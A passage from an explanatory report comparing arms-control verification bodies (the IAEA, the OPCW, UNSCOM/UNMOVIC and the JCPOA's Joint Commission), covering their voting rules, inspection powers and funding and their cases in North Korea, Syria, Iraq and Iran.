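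Acceptance alone would not be enough, because the Board and the Conference must also each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list assigning every member to a geographical area. Mayhew could not find out whether a draft list exists. Some governments told him that even having one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several. Much of the difficulty concerns Israel, because Arab states refused in 1998 to accept it in the Middle East and South Asia area before a peace settlement.

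A member state that belongs to no area group can't run for an elected seat. Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years trying to join a group. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would compete with the Philippines for a Far East seat, and other member states worried that the dispute would disrupt the meeting. After negotiations on the conference floor, the Far East group admitted Kazakhstan. In September 2026, twelve member states still belonged to no area group.

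### What a smaller council gains and loses

In the late 1980s, when several European states proposed a 44-member IAEA Board, the United States argued that a larger Board would find it harder to reach consensus, rely more on negotiation between political blocs, and come to resemble a legislature more than an executive. Italy, Spain and their partners replied that it would be more transparent and would give Africa and the Middle East more responsibility. The two sides also disagreed about whether extra members would make the chair's job harder or easier. The Board did not grow, so these predictions could not be tested.

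A council's advantage over the full membership is clearest when time is short. The OPCW's Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. That might be enough for 41 delegations in The Hague to get instructions from their capitals, but would hardly be enough for 193. Regular members also get to know the technical material, which is hard for delegates who attend a conference for one week a year.

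Most states, however, are seldom on the council. The IAEA elects 11 Board members a year. If the 169 states without designated seats took equal turns, each would start a two-year term about once every 15 years. The enlargement to 43 seats, pending since 1999, would shorten that interval to about 13 years. This would do little for a typical small state, but it would matter more to the five additional states that gained designated seats.

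A council can also reach a different answer from the membership. Suppose 135 of the OPCW's 193 parties, or 70 per cent, favoured a measure that needed two-thirds. The full membership would pass it, but a council of 41 chosen at random would fall short of the required 28 votes about one time in three. Regional quotas make the real Council more geographically representative than a random sample, while the industrial seats make it less representative of small states. Even so, a close result on the Council is poor evidence of what most parties think.

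### Money

The IAEA's Board needs a two-thirds majority of those voting to recommend a budget, so if all 35 members vote, 12 can block it. The General Conference, which also acts by a two-thirds majority, can approve the budget or send it back with recommendations, but can't write its own. A minority too small to stop a particular inspection can therefore put pressure on the agency's whole programme by blocking its budget.

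A large contributor can do more by withholding its dues. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing about a quarter of its $91 million annual budget. The gap was about 20 million euros, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The Times of Israel reported that by October the United States had paid only a fifth of the 17 million euros it owed for the year. The unpaid 13.6 million was about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already used up its reserve of 8 million euros.

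The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December. The pause affected deployments to Syria, where inspectors were preparing for the destruction of the undeclared weapons. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports that she also warned that planned operations would stop on 1 January unless the arrears arrived very soon. A single major contributor can therefore interrupt much of the OPCW's work by paying late, even unintentionally.

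## What inspectors may examine and what they may conclude

The IAEA's Board had 35 seats throughout the 1990s, and the OPCW's Executive Council has always had 41, but their inspectors' powers changed a great deal. The IAEA went from checking what states had declared to looking for what they had left out. The OPCW could at first establish only that somebody had used chemical weapons, and later it could identify who had used them. Since the governing bodies stayed the same size, their size can't explain differences in what inspectors found before and after each change. The new powers may not be the only explanation, because laboratory methods also improved and the Syrian government fell.

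### Looking beyond the declaration

The standard safeguards agreement dates from the early 1970s and covers all nuclear material, declared or not, in a country's peaceful activities. But in practice, inspectors went to declared plants, measured the material at agreed points and compared the results with the operator's accounts. For about twenty years the IAEA reported to its Board, with three exceptions, that no nuclear material had gone from peaceful to military use.

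After Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA's Board affirmed that the agency had to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This required no new treaty because existing agreements already allowed it. They also provided for special inspections, which the IAEA can request if it considers a state's information inadequate. But the agency knew little about undeclared places and did not usually ask to see them.

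North Korea soon tested the Board's resolve. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check this. Plutonium from a reactor includes plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so roughly 5 per cent of it turns into americium in one year and 9 per cent in two. Separating the plutonium chemically removes the americium, so inspectors can tell how long ago the separation took place by measuring how much americium has built up since. The samples pointed to separations in several years, although North Korea had declared that all of its plutonium was separated in 1990.

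The discrepancies suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, but they did not show how much. Waste from the process could have helped to determine the amount. The IAEA asked to see two sites where North Korea seemed to be storing the waste, but North Korea refused.

In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection in North Korea. American satellite images had helped to identify the sites, but Blix could make the request himself, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention another government would have had to make the accusation. North Korea refused again, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT.

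On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. An IAEA document for that year's General Conference records that the Board also reported the agency's "inability to verify" that nobody had diverted nuclear material. The Board did not know whether North Korea had built a bomb or hidden a particular quantity of plutonium, and it claimed neither. It could still make a formal finding because North Korea was obliged to cooperate and had refused. The right to ask for access was therefore useful even though the inspectors never got in.

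The Security Council called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to keep consulting it, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). Inspectors returned to seven declared sites in March 1994, but the North Koreans stopped them from doing some of the agreed work at the plant that separated plutonium, according to another IAEA document. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. The IAEA had found serious problems with the declaration within a year of its first inspections, but it could not force North Korea to open the two sites, and the Security Council did not do so either.

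### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA strengthened its inspections in two stages. It began with measures that existing agreements allowed, such as wiping surfaces in declared plants and testing the dust for traces of nuclear material. Further access required each state's consent. In 1997 the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol as the basis for agreements the IAEA negotiates with individual states, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021).

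A state with a protocol must declare its uranium mines, research on producing nuclear fuel, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The state may cover up sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. At a place the state has not declared, the inspectors' rights are mostly limited to taking environmental samples, and if the state can't admit them, it must try to satisfy them another way.

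The protocol also affects what the IAEA may conclude. If a state has no protocol, the agency will conclude only that the state's declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The agency can extend that conclusion to all of a state's nuclear material if the state has a protocol and the agency has completed a wider evaluation.

At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73 per cent) had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only a safeguards agreement, and four had neither. Many of the 47 have hardly any nuclear material, but two of them, Brazil and Argentina, can enrich uranium. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards because the protocol is voluntary, according to Hiroshima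 for Peace. South Africa, which has a protocol, would like every state to conclude one but accepts that each can choose.

An acceptance rate of 73 per cent is less reassuring if the states most likely to cheat are also the most likely to refuse. Suppose ten states are cheating. All ten accept basic inspections, which would catch an average of two of them a year. Broader inspections would catch half of the states that accept them each year, but only four of the ten accept. Replacing the basic inspections with the broader ones would therefore still catch an average of two a year. Keeping the basic inspections for the six that refuse the broader ones would raise the average to 3.2. The IAEA keeps basic inspections in this way, because a state that refuses the protocol remains under its older agreement.

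Some states have even less inspection than the older agreement normally requires. Those with very little nuclear material can suspend most of the usual procedures by signing a "small quantities protocol". The Board decided in 2005 that the original version of this exemption was a weakness. In its account of safeguards in 2024, the IAEA says that it no longer draws any conclusion about the 15 states that use that version. This policy is sensible because a favourable conclusion based on so little access would be misleading.

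### Evaluating the whole state

During the 2000s the IAEA also began to plan its inspections by considering each country as a whole instead of checking each plant separately, a method called state-level evaluation. Analysts work out how a country could plausibly obtain material for a weapon and what signs each step would leave, then decide where inspectors should look. Besides declarations and inspection results, they use satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments. The method gives inspectors no new right of access.

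A secret programme usually takes several steps, such as obtaining uranium, converting it to a gas and enriching it. If the agency had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each of three steps, independently of the others, it would have about a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) of noticing at least one. Analysts who look at one plant at a time may miss the connection between a purchase in one place and a new building in another.

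When the IAEA explained the method to its members in 2013 and 2014, Russia and several others objected. They feared that inspectors would treat similar states differently for political reasons and rely on intelligence from a state's rivals. The agency replied that it would apply the same method to every state and stay within the limits of each safeguards agreement. The objection has some merit, because counting material by a fixed rule is easier to defend as fair than judging how a country might cheat. But a fixed rule concentrates inspections where there are the most declared plants, which may not be where the risk is greatest.

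### Whether, and then who

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a suspected sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. The OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to an OPCW (2026) report to its Executive Council. It was much harder to establish whether Syria had declared everything. OPCW staff identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and 19 were still unresolved in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

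Chemical attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission, on terms agreed with the Syrian government. The mission could decide whether someone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not who had used them. By July 2023 it had reported on 73 allegations and found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 20 of them (OPCW, 2023). Because these findings did not name the attacker, each side in the civil war could accept them and blame the other.

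The Security Council filled the gap in 2015 by setting up the OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also held Islamic State responsible for attacks at Marea and Um-Housh.

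The mechanism needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, so Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, could end it with a veto. On 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators issued their finding on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension that 11 of the Council's 15 members supported. Russia vetoed two more attempts in November, the second of which had 12 votes in favour, and the mechanism closed.

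### The vote of June 2018

Britain and its allies then asked the parties to the convention to give the OPCW's own staff the job. At a special session in June 2018, 82 states voted in favour, 24 voted against and 26 abstained, according to *Chemical weapons*. The proposal needed two-thirds of those voting, and it received 77 per cent. If the rule had been two-thirds of all members, as it is on the Executive Council, the proposal would have failed, because it would have needed 129 votes.

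Four months later, that stricter rule kept the Council from approving a budget that included money for the new task. Twenty-seven members voted for it, one short of the number needed, while five voted against and eight abstained. The full membership adopted the budget in November by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. Supporters of the broader mandate succeeded partly because they could take the question to a larger body with a more convenient voting rule.

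Russia argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was an important part of that power. Iran objected that the convention gave the OPCW's staff no right to attribute attacks, and Syria called the decision "politicized". Other opponents included India, South Africa and the Philippines. Some states thought the change required a formal amendment to the convention.

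Supporters replied that attribution was within the convention's scope. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), relies on the existing duty of the parties' conference to oversee the convention and review compliance. According to the OPCW (2026), its Investigation and Identification Team only establishes facts. It can conclude that there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that a military unit carried out an attack, but it can't convict anybody or make a final finding that a state broke the convention.

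This is a good answer to Russia's point about coercion, because naming a military unit does not in itself punish anyone. It is a weaker answer on the need for an amendment, because the convention does not explicitly give its inspectors the power to identify attackers, and a majority gave them that power over the objections of 24 states. However, Russia's alternative was to leave attribution to the Security Council, where Russia had just vetoed it three times.

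### What the investigators found

The team began work in June 2019 and had published five reports by January 2026.

| Attack | Weapon | Attributed to | Time from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | Nearly 5 years |
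| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | Over 8 years |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | Over 9 years |

The two longest delays arose partly because the team was going back to older cases. The attack on Douma was the deadliest of those listed, killing 43 people whom the investigators could name (OPCW, 2023). At Saraqib, the investigators checked the accounts of witnesses and victims against a model of how the gas spread (OPCW, 2021).

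The Syrian government denied using chemical weapons and did not recognise the team's authority, Rudaw reported. In the Kafr Zeita case, the investigators considered whether somebody had staged the attack by planting an old chlorine cylinder and filming people pretending to be ill. They examined the corrosion inside the cylinder, its paint and its brass valve for signs of exposure to chlorine, and simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to find out how it could have reached the site. They also used 53 witness statements and advice from nine outside experts. They concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinder, and found no concrete information to support the former government's account.

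Attributing the 2017 sarin attack to Syria also provided evidence that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons by 2014. The parties drew this inference in their 2018 decision, and the Executive Council drew it again in 2020 after the team's first report, according to HSToday. The Fact-Finding Mission's findings alone could not have supported it, because the sarin might have belonged to someone else.

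In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Nine fewer states voted against than in 2018, and eight more abstained. Some opponents may have come to accept the investigators' work, or may just have been unwilling to defend Syria openly.

### After the fall of Assad

The government that replaced Assad in December 2024 let the investigators into the country for the first time. Syria had originally declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected another 100, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. That summer Syria destroyed 42 bombs under OPCW verification, the first such destruction since 2014, according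 to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In early November an OPCW team found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

These discoveries confirm that the OPCW was right to distrust the declaration. They also suggest that a wider mandate can achieve little without access, since the weapons came to light only after the government that hid them had lost power. Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked the Syrians to leave in place. The cylinders were missing, and Syrian officials said somebody had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The OPCW informed all the parties, and Syria opened an investigation.

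The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026. Qatar and 66 other states proposed the decision, and the Council adopted it by consensus, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to lose its rights until it had completed a list of required measures, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The Council restored them while inspectors were still looking for undeclared weapons. Rewarding the new government's cooperation in this way could encourage other states to open up, but the restoration is not a finding that Syria's declaration is complete.

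### Trading access for conclusions

Syria's former government accepted the Fact-Finding Mission, which could not assign blame, but kept out the later team, which could. A narrow mandate may therefore be the only way to gather evidence while a hostile government is in power. The two bodies achieved more together than either could have alone, because the Fact-Finding Mission obtained the Kafr Zeita cylinder in 2017 and the later team used it to identify the attacker. If one body had held both tasks from the start, Syria might never have agreed to its terms.

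The broader mandate also made the OPCW less united. The 2018 review conference failed to agree on a final report, and France and Russia presented rival declarations on behalf of 57 and 26 states. Attribution was the most divisive issue. A third group of states kept quiet, either because they had no strong views or because they saw no way to reconcile the two sides. The OPCW could still function because it decides by voting.

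The staff's duty to identify attackers still applies only to Syria. In Ukraine, battlefield samples contained CS, a riot-control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW has provided technical help, but then Director-General Fernando Arias told the Council in March 2026 that identifying perpetrators in another country would require a new decision by member states. Britain asked for such an investigation in November, after Ukraine published its own report accusing Russia, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

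Arias described an even tighter limit in Sudan, where there are allegations of chemical attacks in the civil war. He had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action, and his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. In 1993, by contrast, Blix could ask for access to the two North Korean sites without waiting for a government to request it.

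## Bodies created for one country: Iraq and Iran

UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger rights than the IAEA had in North Korea. They could go anywhere at any time, because Iraq had just lost a war and accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire. Iran accepted special inspection rules in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. A few powerful states designed each arrangement for a single country. If small, specific bodies work better than large, general ones, the advantage should be visible in these two cases.

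### What the Security Council gave UNSCOM

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where. A new Special Commission, UNSCOM, would then inspect the declared sites. It could also inspect any other site it chose, without an accusation from another government or a vote by a council.

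The IAEA was responsible for nuclear weapons and set up a unit called the Action Team to carry out the inspections. However, UNSCOM designated the undeclared nuclear sites, perhaps because the Council was reluctant to leave this choice to the agency that had missed Iraq's secret programme.

The resolution also made Iraq's export income depend on disarmament, because the ban on Iraqi exports would end when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required of it. Any permanent member could veto that agreement, so Iraq could not be sure that cooperating would ever end the ban. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, Iraq often complained that inspections were just a means of prolonging sanctions. The resolution gave that complaint some basis, although it was also a convenient one for a government with things to hide.

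UNSCOM had 21 commissioners, who advised its executive chairman, first the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus and then Richard Butler of Australia. Governments lent nearly all the staff and paid their salaries. UNSCOM began without an approved budget and depended on donations and frozen Iraqi assets until 1996, when it started to receive 0.8 per cent of the proceeds from permitted oil sales. Chief inspectors had three days of training, and everyone else learned on the job. Many people expected the work to take no more than a year.

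Borrowing staff from governments got the first team into Iraq within two months and gave the inspectorate some of those governments' best people. Very few people had experience of mass-producing nerve agents or putting bacteria into bombs, and most came from a handful of countries. An inspectorate that recruited strictly by geography would have had trouble finding them.

### What the inspectors found and destroyed

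In April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Chronology of Main Events*. In June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors tried to intercept lorries carrying equipment from a secret programme to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. In September the Action Team found documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons work and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. The Acronym Institute notes that the programmes the inspectors uncovered went well beyond what outside intelligence agencies had suspected.

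The chemical and biological programmes took longer to expose. Iraq said in 1991 that it had done only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of much more, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). UNSCOM also collected enough evidence of biological weapons work to make Iraq admit part of it in 1995. Iraq disclosed more after Hussein Kamel, who had run its military industries, defected to Jordan that August.

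UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. However, according to *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003), Iraq itself had declared almost all the weapons destroyed. The missiles were gone before 1993 and the chemical weapons before 1994. After that, inspectors mainly reconstructed the history of the programmes and destroyed production equipment. The destruction therefore owed much to the defeat and sanctions that had made Iraq declare its weapons. UNSCOM's powers to choose sites and question officials probably mattered more for exposing what Iraq had not declared.

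In 1991 Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in secret, without inspectors present. This reduced its arsenal, but nobody could confirm how much was left. Iraq later had to prove that the weapons did not exist, and it had destroyed the best evidence of what had happened to them.

UNSCOM's monitoring also seems to have deterred new work. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq secretly pursued banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped when monitoring became fully operational, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when there were no inspectors in the country. Sanctions were in force throughout, so they can't alone explain the timing. UNMOVIC was itself an inspectorate, so its judgement of inspections may be biased, but the timing supports it.

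### The hidden antennas

Iraq was hiding material from inspectors, so UNSCOM needed intelligence that only a few governments could supply. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane. A separate operation, known to UNSCOM's leaders, used radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi security services that moved the material.

A second eavesdropping operation was much more damaging. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas in the relays to intercept Iraqi military communications. The intercepted messages were useful to American military planners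 but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to a US official, the intelligence agencies wanted their own channel because they could not rely on a multinational body to keep operating.

Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the story. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything unusual. Butler told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

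Iraq had been accusing UNSCOM of spying for years and had barred American inspectors for a time. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. The main newspaper reports appeared over the next three months, so they did not cause the breakdown, but they made it much harder to repair. Reports in January 1999, summarised by the Arms Control Association, said that information from the operation UNSCOM knew about had helped Washington choose targets for the strikes. Iraq had experienced the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it had admitted inspectors and then been bombed, reportedly with the help of what some of them had learned.

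UNSCOM lost its standing with much of the Security Council because of whom its staff worked for, though none of this showed that it was wrong about Iraq's weapons.

### How UNMOVIC changed the design

In early 1999 the Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to review the inspections. The panel wanted monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive, but it also recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Its criticism of borrowed staff carries more weight because 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA.

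Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC that December. Eleven members of the Council voted in favour, while Malaysia and three of the five permanent members (China, France and Russia) abstained, according to Inside Defense.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Lent and paid by governments | UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Money | Donations and frozen assets, later oil sales | Oil sales |
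| Commissioners | 21, meeting twice a year; several also served as inspectors | 16, meeting every three months to review reports and policy |
| Chief inspectors | Reported to the executive chairman | Reported to the director of operations |
| Analysis | The same experts inspected and assessed | A separate division assessed |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for all inspectors |
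| Satellite images | From governments | Also bought commercially |

Article 100 of the UN Charter bars UN employees from taking instructions from any government. Employing inspectors through the UN can't stop a determined spy, but it means that governments no longer pay the inspectors they might want to influence. UNMOVIC's organisational plan, circulated in April 2000 (United Nations, 2000), also said that governments could pass intelligence to the chairman or to a single office, but that UNMOVIC would give them none in return.

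The commissioners served as individuals, although UNMOVIC admits that some still expressed national views. UNMOVIC considered this useful because the commissioners' meetings let the permanent members comment informally on the inspections before an issue reached the Council.

Independence had drawbacks. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, taking much of their knowledge of Iraq with them. The separate analysis division also competed with the field teams for the few experienced people. The Washington Institute argued that the new structure emphasized supervising the chairman more than controlling Iraq, and that UNMOVIC could succeed only if the Security Council supported it.

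Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It let the inspectors in only after American forces gathered in the Gulf and the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441 in November 2002, threatening enforcement if Iraq did not comply. UNMOVIC's design had hardly changed in that time, so it was coercion and great-power agreement that got the inspectors in. The new design may have helped once they arrived, since UNMOVIC says that having staff from many countries made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. But the troops stayed in the region throughout the inspections, so it is hard to know how well the inspectors would have done without them.

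### 111 days in Iraq

Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had never been inspected before. The IAEA carried out another 237 nuclear inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Together, the two bodies averaged almost nine inspections a day. The OPCW, which had dozens of countries to cover, averaged less than one a day in its first seventeen years. The inspections differed in kind, but the comparison suggests that a one-country body's advantage comes from concentrating its effort. That advantage does not depend on having few participants, since UNMOVIC trained inspectors from more than 50 countries.

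Access was much better than it had been in the 1990s. UNMOVIC reported in February 2003 that it had carried out all its inspections without notice, that Iraq had almost always admitted the teams promptly, and that there was no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming (United Nations, 2003). Interviews were harder to arrange, and inspectors interviewed only 14 of the 54 scientists they asked to speak to privately. They visited only seven sites in the southern third of the country before they had to leave.

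The inspectors did find some violations. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision, including 50 of the 75 it said it had deployed. The inspectors also found some empty chemical warheads. Iraq claimed that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 bombs built for biological agents, and excavations by the two commissions accounted for 128 of them. The excavations supported part of Iraq's story but could not show how much biological agent it had made or destroyed.

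In June 2003 Blix, by then UNMOVIC's chairman, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, apart from the missiles. He added that the long list of items Iraq had not accounted for was no shorter, but that an unaccounted-for item did not necessarily exist.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. In the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, Trevor Findlay observes that the group had relatively free access for more than six times as long as UNMOVIC and did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. American troops later came across several thousand old chemical shells and bombs, many of them corroded, that Iraq had made before 1991. The accounts therefore had gaps, but Iraq had not revived its programme.

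Findlay says that UNMOVIC verified that Iraq had essentially disarmed, which is a stronger claim than UNMOVIC made at the time. It reported, correctly, that it had found no active programme and that it could not account for many items. Governments could therefore quote its findings to argue either for or against war.

### Why being right was not enough

The better someone thinks inspectors are at finding weapons, the more a failure to find any should lower their belief that the weapons exist. Suppose two officials are each 80 per cent sure that Iraq is hiding weapons. The first thinks inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of finding them, and the second thinks the chance is 30 per cent. If the inspectors find nothing, the first official's belief should fall to about 29 per cent and the second's to about 74 per cent. Iraq's deceptions in the 1990s made the second official's view easier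 to defend at the time than it looks now, and 111 days of inspections were not enough to settle the matter.

Some governments may not have been open to persuasion. UNMOVIC could only report to the Security Council, and the United States and Britain invaded without the Council's agreement. The units that then searched Iraq for weapons did not ask UNMOVIC for information or help, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). A more confident report in March probably would not have stopped the war.

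UNMOVIC offered to return to Iraq, but the Council never sent it back and closed it in 2007. By then it had a roster of several hundred trained experts, including specialists in missiles and biological weapons, which no permanent organisation inspects. A body created for one country has no obvious reason to continue once that case ends, even if its staff might be useful elsewhere. In its own review, UNMOVIC warned against copying its powers, because future inspections were unlikely to follow a military defeat.

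### Iran's divided arrangement

For Iran, the negotiators used an existing inspectorate and added a small political body. Opponents of the Iranian government revealed secret nuclear work in 2002. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. After years of negotiation, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions in return.

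IAEA staff inspected and reported the facts. A Joint Commission handled disputes under the agreement but had no inspectors of its own. Its eight participants were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The IAEA's Board kept its separate authority to judge whether Iran was complying with its safeguards agreement.

For most decisions the Joint Commission needed consensus, but the agreement made an exception for access to undeclared sites:

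| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The IAEA tells Iran why a site worries it and asks for an explanation. There is no fixed deadline. |
| 0 | If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the IAEA requests access and gives its reasons in writing. |
| 0 to 14 | Iran admits the inspectors, or the two sides try to agree on another way of resolving the concern. |
| 14 to 21 | If they fail, the Joint Commission takes up the dispute. Five of its eight members can decide what Iran should do. |
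| 21 to 24 | Iran carries out the decision. |

Iran had a vote in its own case but could not block access, even with Russia and China on its side, because the United States, the three European countries and the European Union together had the five votes needed to approve it. This was an unusual concession by Iran, and it is hard to imagine Russia or China accepting the same rule for their own facilities.

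Critics of the agreement complained that 24 days would give Iran time to remove evidence. That depends on what Iran was hiding. Uranium leaves microscopic traces that are hard to clean up and do not decay away, so a secret enrichment plant would probably still be detectable. But a few people testing explosives or modelling a bomb on computers could move out in days.

If Iran still refused, another participant could begin a formal complaint, which would take up to 35 days unless the participants extended it. The complaining state could then notify the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The whole process could take 89 days from the original request for access. A Security Council veto usually protects the accused state or its friends, but here a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution to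 keep them lifted.

### From withdrawal to war

The United States left the agreement in 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's nuclear programme enough and did not cover ballistic missiles or regional conflicts. They note that Iran at first continued to comply, as IAEA reports confirmed, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. As in Iraq, the inspectors' findings did not decide American policy. The agreement had an elaborate procedure for handling Iranian violations but could not prevent the United States from leaving.

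The departure also left the three European countries and the European Union with four of the seven remaining votes on access. If five were still necessary, they would have needed Russia, China or Iran to join them. The rule was meant to prevent any single state from blocking access, but one state's departure was enough to let Iran, Russia and China block it together.

From 2019 Iran exceeded the agreement's limits, and in February 2021 it ended the monitoring that went beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far from the roughly 90 per cent normally used in weapons.

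On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), 11 abstained and two did not vote. That was a comfortable majority of those voting, but the resolution would have failed under the OPCW's rule of two-thirds of all members, which would have required 24 votes.

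Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Israel must have planned an attack on that scale long before the vote, so the Board's finding probably did not cause it. But many Iranians saw a connection, and Iran accused the IAEA of preparing the way for the attack. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July.

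In August Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Russia and China proposed a delay, but only four of the Council's 15 members supported it, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia, China and Iran disputed whether this was legal. No veto could stop the procedure, as its designers had intended. However, the pressure behind it had always depended on agreement among the great powers. Russia and China had supported the original sanctions but now rejected their return, which made them much harder to enforce.

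Sanctions also did not bring inspectors back to the most important sites. Iran had agreed in September 2025 on steps towards renewed inspections, but it declared that arrangement void in November, after the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about its uranium. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged facilities, but they had not been to Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan since the bombing. At the end of 2025 the IAEA could not verify where the 440 kilograms of uranium were. Even if Iran later showed inspectors all of it, they would still have to establish what had happened to it since June.

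## Groups that prepare verification before a treaty exists

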